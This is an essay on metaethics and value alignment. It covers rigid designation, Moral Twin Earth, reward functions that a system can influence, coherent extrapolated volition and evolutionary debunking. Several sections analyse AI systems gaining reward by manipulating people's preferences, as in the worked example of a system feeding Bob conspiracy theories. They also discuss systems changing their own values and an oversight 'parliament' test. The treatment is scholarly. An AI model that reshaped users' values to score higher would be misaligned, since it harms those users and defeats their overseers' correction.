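A term that keeps the same reference in this way is a *rigid designator*, meaning that it refers to the same thing in every possible situation. "The highest mountain on Earth" is not rigid, because it would have referred to K2 if K2 had been higher than Everest. "Everest" is rigid, so we can say that Everest would then have been only the second highest. On Kripke and Putnam's account, "water" is rigid too, since it refers to H₂O even when we describe a world whose rivers contain something else.

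Yudkowsky treats "right" in a similar way. The philosopher Toby Ord had summarised his position as the claim that "I should do X" means "I would attempt X if I were fully informed". Yudkowsky rejected the summary. On his view, it means that X answers a particular question, which starts with "What will save my people?" and "How can we all have more fun?" and has perhaps a thousand other parts. Nobody can write the whole question out. Evolution and culture explain why humans ask it, but the question itself is about people and fun, not about human brains. (Yudkowsky has said he doesn't see this as rigid designation, but the term describes well enough how he treats changes in values.)

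Suppose somebody drugs the water supply overnight so that everyone, even the victims, approves of murder. If "good" just means "what people approve of", murder is good the next morning. If "good" rigidly refers to the things people valued before they were drugged, murder is still wrong, because it still ends lives and destroys friendships, even though everyone now says it is right. This is like the old riddle about how many legs a horse would have if we called its tail a leg. The answer is four, because we describe imaginary situations in our own language, not in the language of the people in them.

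The philosopher Richard Chappell explained the view by distinguishing what a word refers to from what fixes its reference. On his reading of Yudkowsky, speakers' desires, perhaps in an idealised form, explain why "right" refers to things like friendship and happiness. But the word refers to those things, not to the desires, so "Murder is wrong" is not a statement about anyone's psychology. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has made the same point about water. What a speaker means by "water" depends partly on facts about her, but when she says "this is water", she is making a claim about the liquid in the glass.

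A dispositional theory such as Lewis's can achieve something similar by adding the word "actually", so that a value is whatever we are *actually* disposed to value under ideal conditions. Even if we had been disposed to value cruelty, it would not have been a value, because we are not actually disposed to value it. Lewis could therefore deny that other dispositions would have made other things valuable, but he took little comfort from this because he thought it made the worry harder to express without removing it.

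The word "actually" isn't even enough to deal with the pill, because it fixes the world but not the date. If people take the pill next Tuesday, then by Wednesday they are actually disposed to approve of murder. The definition therefore has to refer to what we are actually disposed to value *now*, and anyone defending it has to explain why today's dispositions are a better standard than those of 1800.

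### Whether rigidity is only a verbal device

The people who have taken the pill can use the same device. Their word "right" rigidly refers to what *they* value, so "Murder is right" is true in their language even though it is false in ours. Chappell objects that this only hides the relativity, by moving it from what "right" means to why it means that.

Chappell finds two consequences hard to believe. The first is that people could know without investigation that their own most basic values are right, because those values determine what "right" refers to. A defender replied that people don't know their basic values well, so they can still make mistakes. That is true, but it only allows them to be wrong about *what* their basic values are, and Chappell wants it to be possible for the values themselves to be wrong.

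The other consequence is that people with different basic values can't really disagree. If Bob opposes abortion, Jane supports it, and no argument would move either of them, then on this view they mean different things by "wrong." They seem to disagree but are talking past each other, as Jack and Jill were about the forest on Elliot's theory.

Horgan and Timmons's *Troubles on Moral Twin Earth* (1992) builds a famous argument on cases of this kind. It adapts Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is not H₂O. When a visitor from Twin Earth points at a glass of this liquid and says "That's water", and an Earthling says "That isn't water", they do not disagree, because they mean different things by "water". Once they learn some chemistry, they will have nothing left to argue about.

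On *Moral* Twin Earth, people use "right" and "wrong" to praise, blame and make decisions, as we do. Chappell sets out the argument in *Moral Twin Earth* (2011). Suppose "right" refers to whatever property causally regulates a community's practices of praise and blame. On Earth, that property might be maximising happiness. On Moral Twin Earth it is something else, such as keeping to certain duties. Suppose also that a surgeon could save five patients by killing one healthy visitor. If that would maximise happiness, Earthlings speak truly when they call it right, and their twins speak truly when they call it wrong. The theory implies that they don't disagree, but they certainly seem to, and the apparent disagreement would continue after both sides had learned everything about what regulates their words.

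*A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* explains that, on this objection, causal theories of reference are plausible for names and for kinds such as water, but not for moral words. The objection therefore challenges the comparison between "right" and "water" that makes the rigid account attractive. Levy notes in *Moore on Twin Earth* that Horgan and Timmons originally aimed it at Richard Boyd's moral realism, but Freiman's *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* lists dispositional theories of value among those it threatens. Sean Holland extended it to theories that compare values with colours. *Problems for Moral Twin Earth Arguments* replies that his extension works only against theories that define value *directly* in terms of responses.

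Merli, in *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002), argues that the thought experiment leaves out a lot and loses its force once the details are filled in, and that anyone who takes its stipulations seriously has reason to revise their first impression. He also proposes treating the final "ought" before an action as an expression of attitude rather than a description. The Earthling and the twin could then both be right about what their other moral words describe and still clash over what the surgeon ought to do. Jorn Sonderholm argued in 2013 that the intuitions behind the thought experiment are unreliable. Horgan and Timmons denied this in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*.

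Merli's last proposal seems the most promising, because it explains why the argument about the surgeon continues when the argument about water stops. The two communities still have to decide whether to let him operate, however much they learn about their languages. So the thought experiment is good evidence that "right" does not work like "water", but weaker evidence that there is a single property both communities are trying to describe. One of Yudkowsky's defenders argued that we can't expect anything more objective than his account, since information about morality exists only in minds like ours and many possible minds lack it. Chappell answered that this gives no reason to prefer Yudkowsky's theory to the error theory, on which nothing is right or wrong.

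In a value learner, however, rigidity changes what the system does, so it is more than a verbal device. Suppose the programmer defines the target as what he wants on the day he switches the system on. If the system then makes him want Y instead of X and produces 30 units of Y, it scores 0. Producing 20 units of X would score 20, so the system no longer gains anything by changing what he wants. Two developers could agree about this and still disagree completely about metaethics. The drawback is that the system will also keep pursuing any mistaken or short-sighted values he had that day.

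### Reward functions that a system can influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied this trade-off mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The usual model in reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has states of the world, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a single reward function. Their *dynamic reward MDP* adds *cognitive states*. A cognitive state θ includes anything about a person that affects how she evaluates things, and each one has its own reward function R_θ. When the system takes action a in world state s and the person is in cognitive state θ, the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ is T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

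In this setting, each of the person's possible selves can score the same event differently. If some policy is best under all their reward functions, these differences do no harm. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the setting *normatively ambiguous*, and the developers have to decide whose scores count.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Ordinary Bob rates this at −100 each time, but seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates it at +100. If the system leaves him alone, he goes back to normal. Suppose that leaving him alone scores 0, and that the system plans for five days. These are the totals for showing him a conspiracy theory every day:

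| Whose ratings count | Bob starts out ordinary | Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob at the start** | 5 × −100 = −500, so the system leaves him alone | 5 × 100 = 500, so it shows them |
| **Bob at each moment** | −100 + 4 × 100 = 300, so it shows them | 5 × 100 = 500, so it shows them |
| **Bob at the end** | 5 × 100 = 500, so it shows them | 5 × 100 = 500, so it shows them |

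Judging the system by Bob's initial values protects him if he starts out ordinary, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he starts out as one. Suppose he recovers by chance on the third day and wants to be left alone. His initial self would still give +100 for another conspiracy theory, so the system draws him back in. Judging by his later values rewards the system for manipulating him. If only his final opinion counts, the system is rewarded for this even when it plans for a single day, because Bob ends up glad that it happened.

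If Bob's opinion at each moment counts, manipulating him yields the same total reward as leaving him alone over two days, and more from the third day on. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, in settings with two reward functions and an irreversible change between them, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change if the changed person can be kept more satisfied on average, by any fixed margin, than the unchanged person ever could be. The loss happens once and the gain recurs, so a gain of one point a day makes up for a loss of 100 points after 100 days. But short-sighted planning causes other problems, since a system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which gets a click today and loses the user's trust tomorrow.

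Fixing the target at a person's initial values doesn't guarantee that the system will leave those values alone. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. A system that serves his initial values will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though the new Derek rates every day of it at −10. Rigid designation removes the system's incentive to make people easier to please, but the system may still change them while giving them what they first wanted.

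Carroll and colleagues argue that the numbers alone don't justify discounting the conspiracy theorist's opinion on the grounds that the system manipulated him into it. The same numbers fit other stories, including some in which the influence seems welcome. For example, a man might hate the idea of running, rate his first run at −100, and love it ever after. Nothing in the mathematics distinguishes him from Bob. So even if we knew exactly how somebody would respond in every possible state of mind, we would still not know which responses should settle what is good for him.

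### Eight criteria and what they assume

Carroll and colleagues compared eight criteria for whose evaluations count. All of them treat what a person values in a given state of mind as a fact about that mind, which requires only the trivial reading. As accounts of what is *good* for the person, most of them would go beyond the trivial reading, because they would let somebody's responses determine what is good. The last column of the table shows what each criterion would imply.

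| Criterion | Whose evaluations count | Main difficulty | If it defined what is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real-time reward** | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please | Substantive, and changes whenever their responses do |
| **Final reward** | The person's at the end, for the whole period | Rewards any manipulation that lasts | Substantive, settled by later responses |
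| **Initial reward** | The person's at the start, for the whole period | Locks people in | Substantive but rigid |
| **Natural shifts** | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people's values improve | Substantive, settled by hypothetical responses |
| **Constrained real-time reward** | The person's at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often permits only inaction | Substantive, with a limit on what may change the responses |
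| **Myopic reward** | The person's at the present step only | Can still favour clickbait | Substantive, settled by present responses |
| **Privileged reward** | One chosen set, such as idealised preferences | Somebody has to choose the set | Substantive if it is chosen because an idealised self would have it, stance-independent if because it is correct anyway |
| **ParetoUD** | Those of every state of mind the person could reach | Often permits only inaction | Leaves open whose responses settle it |

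ParetoUD (Pareto-unambiguous desirability) is Carroll and colleagues' own cautious proposal. A policy is acceptable only if every reachable self considers it at least as good as inaction. Among the acceptable policies, the system chooses one that no other beats in one self's judgment without doing worse in another's. Ordinary Bob would veto the conspiracy theories, so the system would do nothing. But the rule also gives a veto to selves nobody would want to consult. If the system could make everyone approve of murder, it would need the approval of those selves for anything it did. A more capable system can presumably bring about more states of mind, so more selves would have a veto and the system might be allowed to do less.

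Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person has one true reward function behind all the changes, or that anyone could learn it if it existed, so looking for one may not avoid the choice. They informally define a reward function as whatever the best available learning technique would output when applied to how a person currently evaluates things. This is convenient for their analysis, but if it defined the target, the best technique could never be wrong. As they acknowledge, the definition also counts too much as a change in values. For example, a woman who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want another one, but her values presumably haven't changed.

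They conclude that every criterion either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They remain fairly hopeful because people manage to help their changing friends acceptably without a theory of how to do it. This is somewhat reassuring, but friends can rarely change each other as quickly or systematically as the systems in these examples can change people.

### Later work on influence

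The wording of a question can affect what people say they want. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers reworded the question people answered when comparing pieces of behaviour, so that their answers would better fit the mathematical model used to learn from them. A wording based on how much each piece of behaviour changed the expected outcome led to better-aligned reward functions. A wording based on regret helped with larger sets of answers but not with smaller ones. These results show that a value learner's evidence depends partly on choices its developers make before it starts learning. They don't show that the wording changed what anybody wanted, because they concern only the preferences people expressed.

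Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that influence is natural and unavoidable, so developers should govern it rather than try to eliminate it. They criticise ParetoUD because inaction always satisfies it and, in practice, it would probably often recommend inaction. They propose that a system try to increase a person's true well-being, which it can only estimate, within limits on how it may change her. They understand well-being, their target, as including both objective flourishing, which her responses may not determine, and the satisfaction of her preferences, which her responses do determine.

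One of the limits is *inner coherence*. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. They measure how much these layers conflict at each moment, add up the conflict over time, and require the total to stay below a limit. Suppose the tired woman's craving for her game conflicts with her loyalty to her sick friend by 0.6 units each evening, and the limit for ten evenings is 5. Her total of 6 is too high. The assistant could reduce it by making it easier for her to visit her friend, or by persuading her that the friend doesn't matter. Both would make her more coherent, so the requirement doesn't favor either.

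Another limit is *reflective endorsement*, which requires that the person not be too dissatisfied when she looks back on what happened. But she looks back with the preferences she has at the end, so this limit has the same weakness as the final-reward criterion. Bob the committed conspiracy theorist has no regrets, and neither do the people who took the murder pill. Kanwal and Tran also want people's values to remain grounded in evidence and protected against manipulation. Since reflective endorsement doesn't exclude the pill, these requirements would have to, and they depend on being able to tell manipulation from legitimate influence.

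### Which changes of value are legitimate

This distinction is needed only if people's deepest values change. Ammann (2023) argues in *Premise One* that they do, and describes three kinds of change with an example of each. Anna *replaces* a value when she comes to care about animals and stops eating meat. Bob *develops* his values when he adds compassion to the courage he already valued. Clara *refines* her idea of honesty when she extends it from not telling lies to not deceiving people in other ways. Ammann says such a change is genuine only if it could have gone differently. Otherwise, the person was only uncovering a latent value.

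Ammann gives the example of a child who hates violence. The child could grow up to be a pacifist, or to believe that the state needs a monopoly on force to minimize violence. The child's early hatred of violence need not determine which. She also argues that nobody is born with a complete picture of the world, so people meet situations they have never considered and have to form new values about them.

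The argument from new situations is less convincing than the example of the child. A calculator can add two numbers that nobody has added before using the same rules of addition, and an existing value might apply in the same way to a situation its owner has never imagined. As Ammann recognises, a person who loses interest in a yellow box when the chocolates inside run out has not changed her mind about chocolate. But the child's hatred of violence doesn't seem to work like addition, since both adult views are reasonable ways of developing it. In such cases the child's present values don't fully determine a later target, even for a system that knows them perfectly.

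Ammann's next premise is that some of these changes are legitimate and others are not. One possible test is whether people would approve of the change, judging by their earlier values. Yudkowsky suggested something like this when Ord pressed him about whose question "should" refers to. He said that a person's starting point includes a specification of how it changes, for example in response to moral arguments. She makes moral progress if her values change as the specification provides, but is harmed if a hostile AI reprograms her brain. This criterion is substantive because her responses determine which changes are legitimate, but rigid because they are the responses she starts with.

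The criterion works well in some hard cases. Tom McCabe, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, asked what an AI system should do if somebody reprogrammed everyone to like murder. Another commenter wanted the system to change everybody back or otherwise prevent the killing, and refused to take murder-lovers' moral arguments seriously. McCabe then asked whether somebody born in 1800 who travelled to the present should refuse to listen to arguments against slavery. On Yudkowsky's account, the time traveller should listen if his own values already give weight to arguments, whereas reprogramming people, like giving them the murder pill, changes their values without giving them a reason.

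But Ord pointed out that a person's first set of values might approve of a change to a second set, and the second might approve of a change to a third, even though the first would not approve of the third. For example, a devout young woman may welcome becoming more open-minded, and once she is, she may welcome giving up her faith, which would have horrified her at the start. She has made progress twice if we judge each step by the values she held just before it, but she has changed for the worse if we judge the overall result by her original values.

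Agnes Callard's account of *aspiration*, which Ammann discusses, suggests looking at how people take part in changing themselves. Someone who wants to appreciate poetry but doesn't yet enjoy it may keep reading because she senses something good in it that she doesn't fully understand. She guides her own change, whereas Bob's system guides his. Looking at who guides the change distinguishes cases that look identical in Carroll and colleagues' mathematics. But some legitimate changes aren't self-guided. Children don't choose most of what shapes their values, and becoming a parent can transform people in ways they could not have foreseen or guided.

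Callard's account also fits badly with the view that a person's present responses determine what is good for her, because there would then be nothing good in poetry for the reader to sense until she valued it. The account fits better with the view that poetry is good whatever she thinks of it, or that its value for her depends on how she would respond once she understood it.

A developer could instead list acceptable ways of changing people, for example by allowing honest argument and forbidding deception and drugs. A system could follow such a list without deciding which of a person's selves is right. But if people's responses determine everything that is valuable, they also determine which methods belong on the list, and people who had taken the murder pill might well approve of putting it in the water supply. The developer would have to reject their opinion using her own standards, which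 the pill has not changed.

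## What the target is if people can be wrong about what is valuable

A developer who keeps the murder pill out of the water supply thinks that people who have taken it are wrong about murder. Yet a system that studied those people thoroughly could correctly describe all their desires and principles, including the fact that they value killing. Whether killing is worth valuing is a further question, and more data about them does not obviously answer it.

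Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that studying what people choose or believe isn't enough to work out what an AI system ought to do, because people could be mistaken. One of his examples, taken from the economist Amartya Sen, is a person who has had few opportunities and has learned to expect little. She may want very little as a result, so a system that learned her wants perfectly would give her very little.

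The two main accounts differ on what such a person could be wrong about. On one, she is wrong about what she would want if she knew more and thought harder, so the target is an idealised version of her own attitudes. On the other, held by robust realists, she is wrong about what is good regardless of what she or anyone else would want.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. A friend who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked but has not really helped him. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

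Fred's mistake about the boxes is only a mistake about means. In a harder example, he decides to kill Steve and explains that somebody has to stop Steve from hurting people. His real motive is hatred, though he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill. If the hatred faded, he would be horrified at having planned the murder. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition. To reach this conclusion, Yudkowsky has to correct Fred's factual beliefs and also keep one of Fred's attitudes while dropping another that conflicts with it.

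Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this idea to everyone at once. It is what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had developed further in one another's company. Nobody has built a system that could compute it, but Yudkowsky's description implies roughly these steps:

1. The system models each person's mind, perhaps from a complete readout of the brain.
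2. It predicts how each person's wishes would change with more knowledge, more thought, the changes of character they hope for, and the company of others who were changing too.
3. It estimates how unpredictable each result is (*spread*), how far it contradicts itself (*muddle*), and how hard it would be to explain to the person today (*distance*).
4. It looks for wishes that many people's results share. Strength counts as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%.
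5. It acts on these shared wishes, but needs much more agreement to bring about something specific than to prevent something.

If the results are too chaotic, the system should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. Yudkowsky changed his mind while writing and moved the rules about agreement and influence out of the core proposal, because he worried that a system that always had to compromise might never find enough agreement to replace a bad rule. He saw CEV's main purpose as working out what system humanity would want to run next, which might be nothing like CEV.

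CEV allows for nearly everyone being wrong about what is valuable. Yudkowsky asks whether some normal modern practice will one day look the way slavery looks to us, and he wants the extrapolation to go far enough to find out. He leaves room for two views of the result. Someone who thinks that attitudes create value could treat CEV as the definition of what is valuable. A robust realist could treat it as an instrument for finding out what is valuable, since Yudkowsky expects the extrapolation to turn up any moral argument that would convince every open-minded human.

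### Why idealised attitudes should count

If attitudes create value, it is not obvious why anyone should idealise them. David Enoch raised this question in 2005 with an analogy that *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) discusses at length. A person who wants to know the time has good reason to clean her watch and charge its battery, because the time does not depend on the watch, and a well-kept watch is more likely to show it correctly. If the time were whatever her watch showed, even a dirty watch would be right by definition, and she would have no reason to clean it.

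Similarly, if the tired woman's desires make things good for her, her present desires ought to do so, however tired and badly informed she is. Enoch suspected that theorists start with people's actual desires, find that these give embarrassing results, and idealise to avoid them. But the results are embarrassing only to someone who already has an opinion about what is good for people. Enoch exempted theorists who openly set out to revise the ordinary concept of value, and Sobel points out that many of the best-known idealisers do this.

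Sobel also thinks there is a better reason to idealise, which he illustrates with ice cream. Experimenters who want to know which flavour someone likes best might have her cleanse her palate between tastings and vary the order, so that she reacts to the ice cream and not to the toothpaste she used an hour ago. They need no opinion about which flavour she *ought* to like, and they could run the test without knowing which flavour was in which bowl. Similarly, a woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart, and does not know how badly they would get on, wants the marriage she imagines. She wants the actual marriage only if her desire would survive an accurate picture of it. On Sobel's view, then, idealisation supplies facts about what the options are like, not about which option is good.

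Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel's reason seems good enough to justify giving people more information, but CEV does more than that. Sobel himself says an idealisation loses this justification to the extent that it cannot promise an accurate forecast of the options. Removing Fred's hatred does not give him a more accurate picture of Steve's death, since he might picture it perfectly and want it even more. Defenders of this part of CEV have to argue that Fred's wish to be free of hatred should count for more than the hatred itself. Michael Smith has argued that Humean theories, which derive reasons from desires, cannot explain why a desire about desires should override a stronger one.

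### Whether a fully informed self has authority

Philosophers had already developed a version of idealisation for individuals, called the *full-information account*. Norlin (1995), who reviewed the philosopher Connie Rosati's critique of such accounts, explains that they define what is good for a person as roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood, in imagination as well as in theory, her situation and the lives open to her. The imagined, fully informed version of her acts as an "Ideal Advisor".

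Sobel defended these accounts against Enoch, but he had attacked them himself in 1994. An adviser who compares lives has to know what each one is like from the inside, and Sobel doubted that one person could know this about all of them. For example, someone who has already had many kisses can't find out what another would have been like if it had been her first. Similarly, a woman who has imagined living through forty careers on five continents can no longer learn what it is like to spend seventy years in one village and never wonder about anywhere else. In 2009 Sobel still thought informed-desire accounts were the most plausible available, though he granted that serious objections remained.

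Rosati's main concern is whether the judgements of our fully informed selves have authority over us. She argues that they don't, and that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, explains one of her reasons. A full-information account identifies a person with her current motives, but she may have ideals about what kind of person to be that conflict with those motives. Beaulieu replies that ideals are motives too, so the extrapolation can include them. That answers the objection about ideals, but not Rosati's worry about how much a person would have to change to become fully informed. If we enlarged the tired woman's memory and imagination until she could grasp every life open to her, she might find her friendship with the sick neighbour trivial and care mostly about things she can't now understand.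 It is unclear why those attitudes should settle what is good for her today any more than a stranger's should.

Yudkowsky's notion of distance offers a partial answer. He imagines that our remote future selves have an 80% chance of attaching enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot follow. He thinks this wouldn't be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but would probably be a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecake we have. This caution is sensible if extrapolation is a tool for finding out what is valuable, because long predictions go wrong. It makes much less sense if the remote selves' attitudes create value, because then the cheesecake really is enormously valuable, and our failure to understand why is no reason to discount it.

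### When the order of experiences matters

Some philosophers who favour idealisation worry that there are many reasonable ways to idealise the same person, and that these produce idealised versions with different values. This can happen even if none of the idealisations involves a mistake.

The tired woman divides her spare energy between looking after other people and writing songs. Let w be the share of her concern that goes to other people, starting at 0.5. To learn what each life is like, her idealised self spends one year nursing a dying aunt and another writing songs in a cabin. Each year moves her halfway towards complete devotion to the life she is leading. The year of nursing changes w to (w + 1)/2, and the year of songwriting changes it to w/2.

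| Order | At the start | After one year | After two years | What she then puts first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nursing, then songs** | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | Her songs |
| **Songs, then nursing** | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 | Other people |

Both versions of her have lived both lives and know the same facts about them, but they disagree about what matters most. The latest year may have too much influence, but its effect never wears off, however long she keeps alternating. After many rounds she ends every year of nursing with w close to 2/3 and every year of songwriting with w close to 1/3. Averaging the results of the two orders doesn't help either, because it gives exactly 0.5, which is where she started.

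The opposite pattern, in which an early experience closes people to later ones, seems just as common in real life. A man who joins a monastery at twenty and a trading floor at forty will probably value the trading floor less than if he had started there. The numbers in the example are invented, and nobody knows whether real people would converge if they reflected for long enough. Yudkowsky expected at least some divergence, since he thought that different possible futures of Fred, each well educated in AI, would probably write different AIs. He would count the woman's case as spread, and CEV would leave the choice to her. That seems like good policy, but it also means that this question does not yet have a right answer for the system to find.

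### Whether the choice of procedure brings the observer back

Somebody has to decide the order in which the woman's idealised self has her experiences, how she should balance general principles against her reactions to particular cases, and when she has reflected enough. Even if she reflects for a thousand years, a critic can ask whether another thousand would have changed the answer. If the developers make these decisions, then what is good for her depends partly on them. This is a new way for her good to depend on observers, because even if there were one correct description of her present attitudes, different observers could still extrapolate them differently.

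If attitudes create value, the developers can't derive a procedure from the facts alone. If the facts settled how much weight songs deserve against a dying aunt, there would have been no need to say that attitudes create value. The developers could ask the woman which procedure she prefers, but she may have no view, or several. If her answer is final, she can't be wrong about it, even if she picks a procedure that would make her a fanatic. They could instead ask which procedure she would prefer if she were idealised, but they need a procedure to find that out. It isn't enough that the person a procedure produces would approve of it, since someone who took the murder pill would approve of the pill too.

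Yudkowsky wanted CEV to extrapolate people in the way they wish it to, so he faces the same circularity as Steiner, who proposed to interpret people as they want to be interpreted. He accepted that programmers must supply a first definition of volition that works well enough to find a better one, and that different first definitions might lead to different end points. If several end points were each the best by their own standards, he was content with any of them, provided that humanity ended up in a "Nice Place to Live". This answer relies on a judgement about niceness that none of the procedures has supplied.

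Street's *constructivism* offers a better reply. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) describes it as the view that moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would construct from the moral stances people actually take. A constructivist can say that this procedure is part of valuing anything at all, so observers do not add it from outside. Suppose the woman says that she wants above all to feed her friend and knows that she has to go to the shop to do it, but sees no reason whatever to go. Then she does not really have that aim. Anyone who values anything already accepts some standards of this kind, so an observer who applies them to her is working out what follows from her own values.

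This rules out many procedures, since developers can't extrapolate the woman's values by standards unrelated to her. But both orders in the example lead to consistent values, so consistency can't choose between them. A constructivist could accept this and say that there is no fact about whether songs or other people matter more to her until she makes up her mind. Yudkowsky came close to saying so. He thought it unlikely that there was a single theory of what we should care about to discover, and wrote that in that case people would have to find the answer "the hard way, by making the decision".

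Observer-relativity therefore partly returns. If every reasonable procedure leaves the woman caring whether her friend eats, a system that lets the friend go hungry is wrong about her idealised values, whichever procedure the developers chose. Where reasonable procedures disagree, the answer depends on who chooses between them. It can still be learner-independent, as long as the system doesn't make that choice.

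### Value that no attitude settles

Robust realists hold that no extrapolation of anyone's attitudes settles whether the woman's errand is good. On their view, even if happiness is the only good thing, nobody's attitudes make it good, so the fact that happiness is good does not depend on minds.

Realists can easily answer Enoch's question. They should prefer the judgements of calm, informed people because those judgements are more likely to be correct. But realists use such judgements only to find out what is valuable, not to define it as idealisers do, so even a perfect extrapolation could give the wrong answer.

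Dale and Saad distinguish two ways to aim a system at such a target. Developers can state a moral principle *directly*, for example that the system should treat everyone equally unless inequality benefits the worst off, but they then risk stating the wrong one. Or they can specify the target *indirectly*, as whatever the true moral theory recommends, and leave the system to work out what that is. The system would presumably start with people's moral views, and how much it could learn from those views would depend on how reliable they are.

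Suppose the household assistant has no idea whether some act is right, and asks five people, who all say that it is. If each of them judges such questions correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others, each answer multiplies the odds by 7/3, which brings them to about 69 to 1, or 99% confidence. If the five merely repeat what the same teacher told them, and she is right 70% of the time, their answers give no more evidence than hers alone, and the assistant should be 70% confident. If she picked her opinions by tossing a coin, it should stay at 50%. The five answers are identical in all three cases, so the assistant needs other evidence to tell the cases apart. If, as Wright suspected, moral facts explain little except through people's judgements, it will find little such evidence besides other moral opinions.

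### The evolutionary debunking argument

Street's best-known argument, from 2006, implies that humanity is in roughly the position of the five pupils. Dale and Saad introduce such arguments with a thought experiment adapted from Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody once gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have any reason to hold it.

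On Street's view, natural selection has acted on our values much like the pill. Parents who cared about their children's survival left more descendants, and would have done so whether or not children's survival is good in the realist's sense. There is no reason to think that knowing moral truths helped anyone reproduce. So if moral truths are independent of our attitudes, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our attitudes matched them. Eyesight is different, because an ancestor who saw accurately where a cliff ended was less likely to fall off it.

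Realists can reply that survival and cooperation really are good, in which case natural selection pushed our values roughly towards the truth, though not because they were true. Street's supporters will object that "survival is good" is one of the beliefs in doubt. But we can't check our eyesight without using our senses either, and some critics think that the argument would, if it worked, undermine many beliefs besides moral ones. The dispute is unresolved. Narrower debunking arguments may be more persuasive. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolutionary explanations undercut egoism but not the belief in universal benevolence, and other philosophers have tried to debunk the desire for retribution and the preference for our own species.

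Street took her argument as a reason to give up stance-independence, not to conclude that nothing is valuable. Dale and Saad compare this with etiquette. Nobody worries that history gave a country the wrong table manners, because the country's attitudes settle what counts as good manners there. If our attitudes also settle what is valuable, there is no coincidence to explain.

### What debunking means for a value learner

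According to the most ambitious debunking argument, our values are deeply mistaken and we have no way to correct them. Dale and Saad point out that developers would then have no target they could defend. Telling the system to pursue "whatever is truly right" would not help, because the judgement that this is a suitable target is also one of our values. Developers also cannot adopt constructivism just because it makes the problem easier to solve, since being convenient does not make a theory more likely to be true.

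Dale and Saad doubt that constructivism fully protects our values from debunking. They suggest that evolution could have misled us about constructivism itself, which is a claim *about* morality and is not made true by anyone's moral stance. This is not very worrying unless someone can explain why natural selection would have favoured a belief in constructivism. Their better example is someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong, but who would give up this belief after full reflection because of certain facts about how it evolved. Evidence for those facts is then evidence that she is wrong by her own standards. So a system that aims at people's idealised values may have to study where those values came from, though in this example debunking corrects only one value.

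Even a bad argument matters if it convinces a powerful system. A system that met debunking arguments only after its training might change its values unexpectedly. Developers could hardly keep the arguments from it for long, because the premises are scattered across the data that make it useful. If they trained it to accept every such argument, it might soon lose the values they wanted it to have. It would also face a debunking argument about its own values, since it would know that humans had shaped them deliberately and that humans often influence others in ways that have nothing to do with truth.

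Dale and Saad therefore want systems to err on the side of changing their values too little, and to let human overseers correct them. They propose a "parliament" of AI systems with different outlooks that acts only when most or all members agree. In one test they suggest, copies of the same language model play a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. The three read made-up evidence that evolution gave us the belief that early death is bad for reasons unconnected to any moral facts. They then vote on whether to kill a human, who they don't know is fictional, in exchange for a slightly larger budget. Under a unanimity rule, one vote against would block the killing.

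This arrangement would be useful protection against a single persuasive bad argument, but it would also protect whatever values the members started with. Slaveholders could have used it against abolitionists' arguments, so its value depends largely on whether the overseers can tell good arguments from bad ones.

### Aligning a system with beliefs about value

Gabriel thinks that the dispute between realists and their opponents matters less for alignment than one might expect. He argues that even if objective values exist, developers can in practice align a system only with some set of beliefs about value. Ideally those beliefs would be true, but following a community's moral beliefs may be wise even if they are false, because they help people cooperate and would rule out many malicious goals.

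Gabriel would not want developers to build the true moral theory into a powerful system even if they had found it. Reasonable people hold conflicting moral views, and the developers probably couldn't convince everyone else by evidence and argument, so they would end up imposing the theory on people who rejected it. He looks instead for principles that people could accept as fair while still disagreeing about morality. Human rights are one candidate, since different traditions support them for different reasons. He also considers principles that people would choose behind John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society or their moral beliefs, and principles that people reach through voting and discussion.

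A system can treat people's moral beliefs as its target or as evidence about what is valuable. Gabriel is right that developers have access to value only through somebody's beliefs. Physicists also have access to the mass of the electron only through somebody's measurements, but their target is the mass itself. The choice of target matters when people's beliefs are wrong. In a society where nearly everyone accepted slavery, supporting slavery would not count as a mistake for a system whose target was the society's beliefs. A system that treated those beliefs as evidence could detect that the arguments for slavery relied on falsehoods about the people enslaved, and infer that the majority was probably wrong. However, such a system might also overrule the majority when the majority was right.

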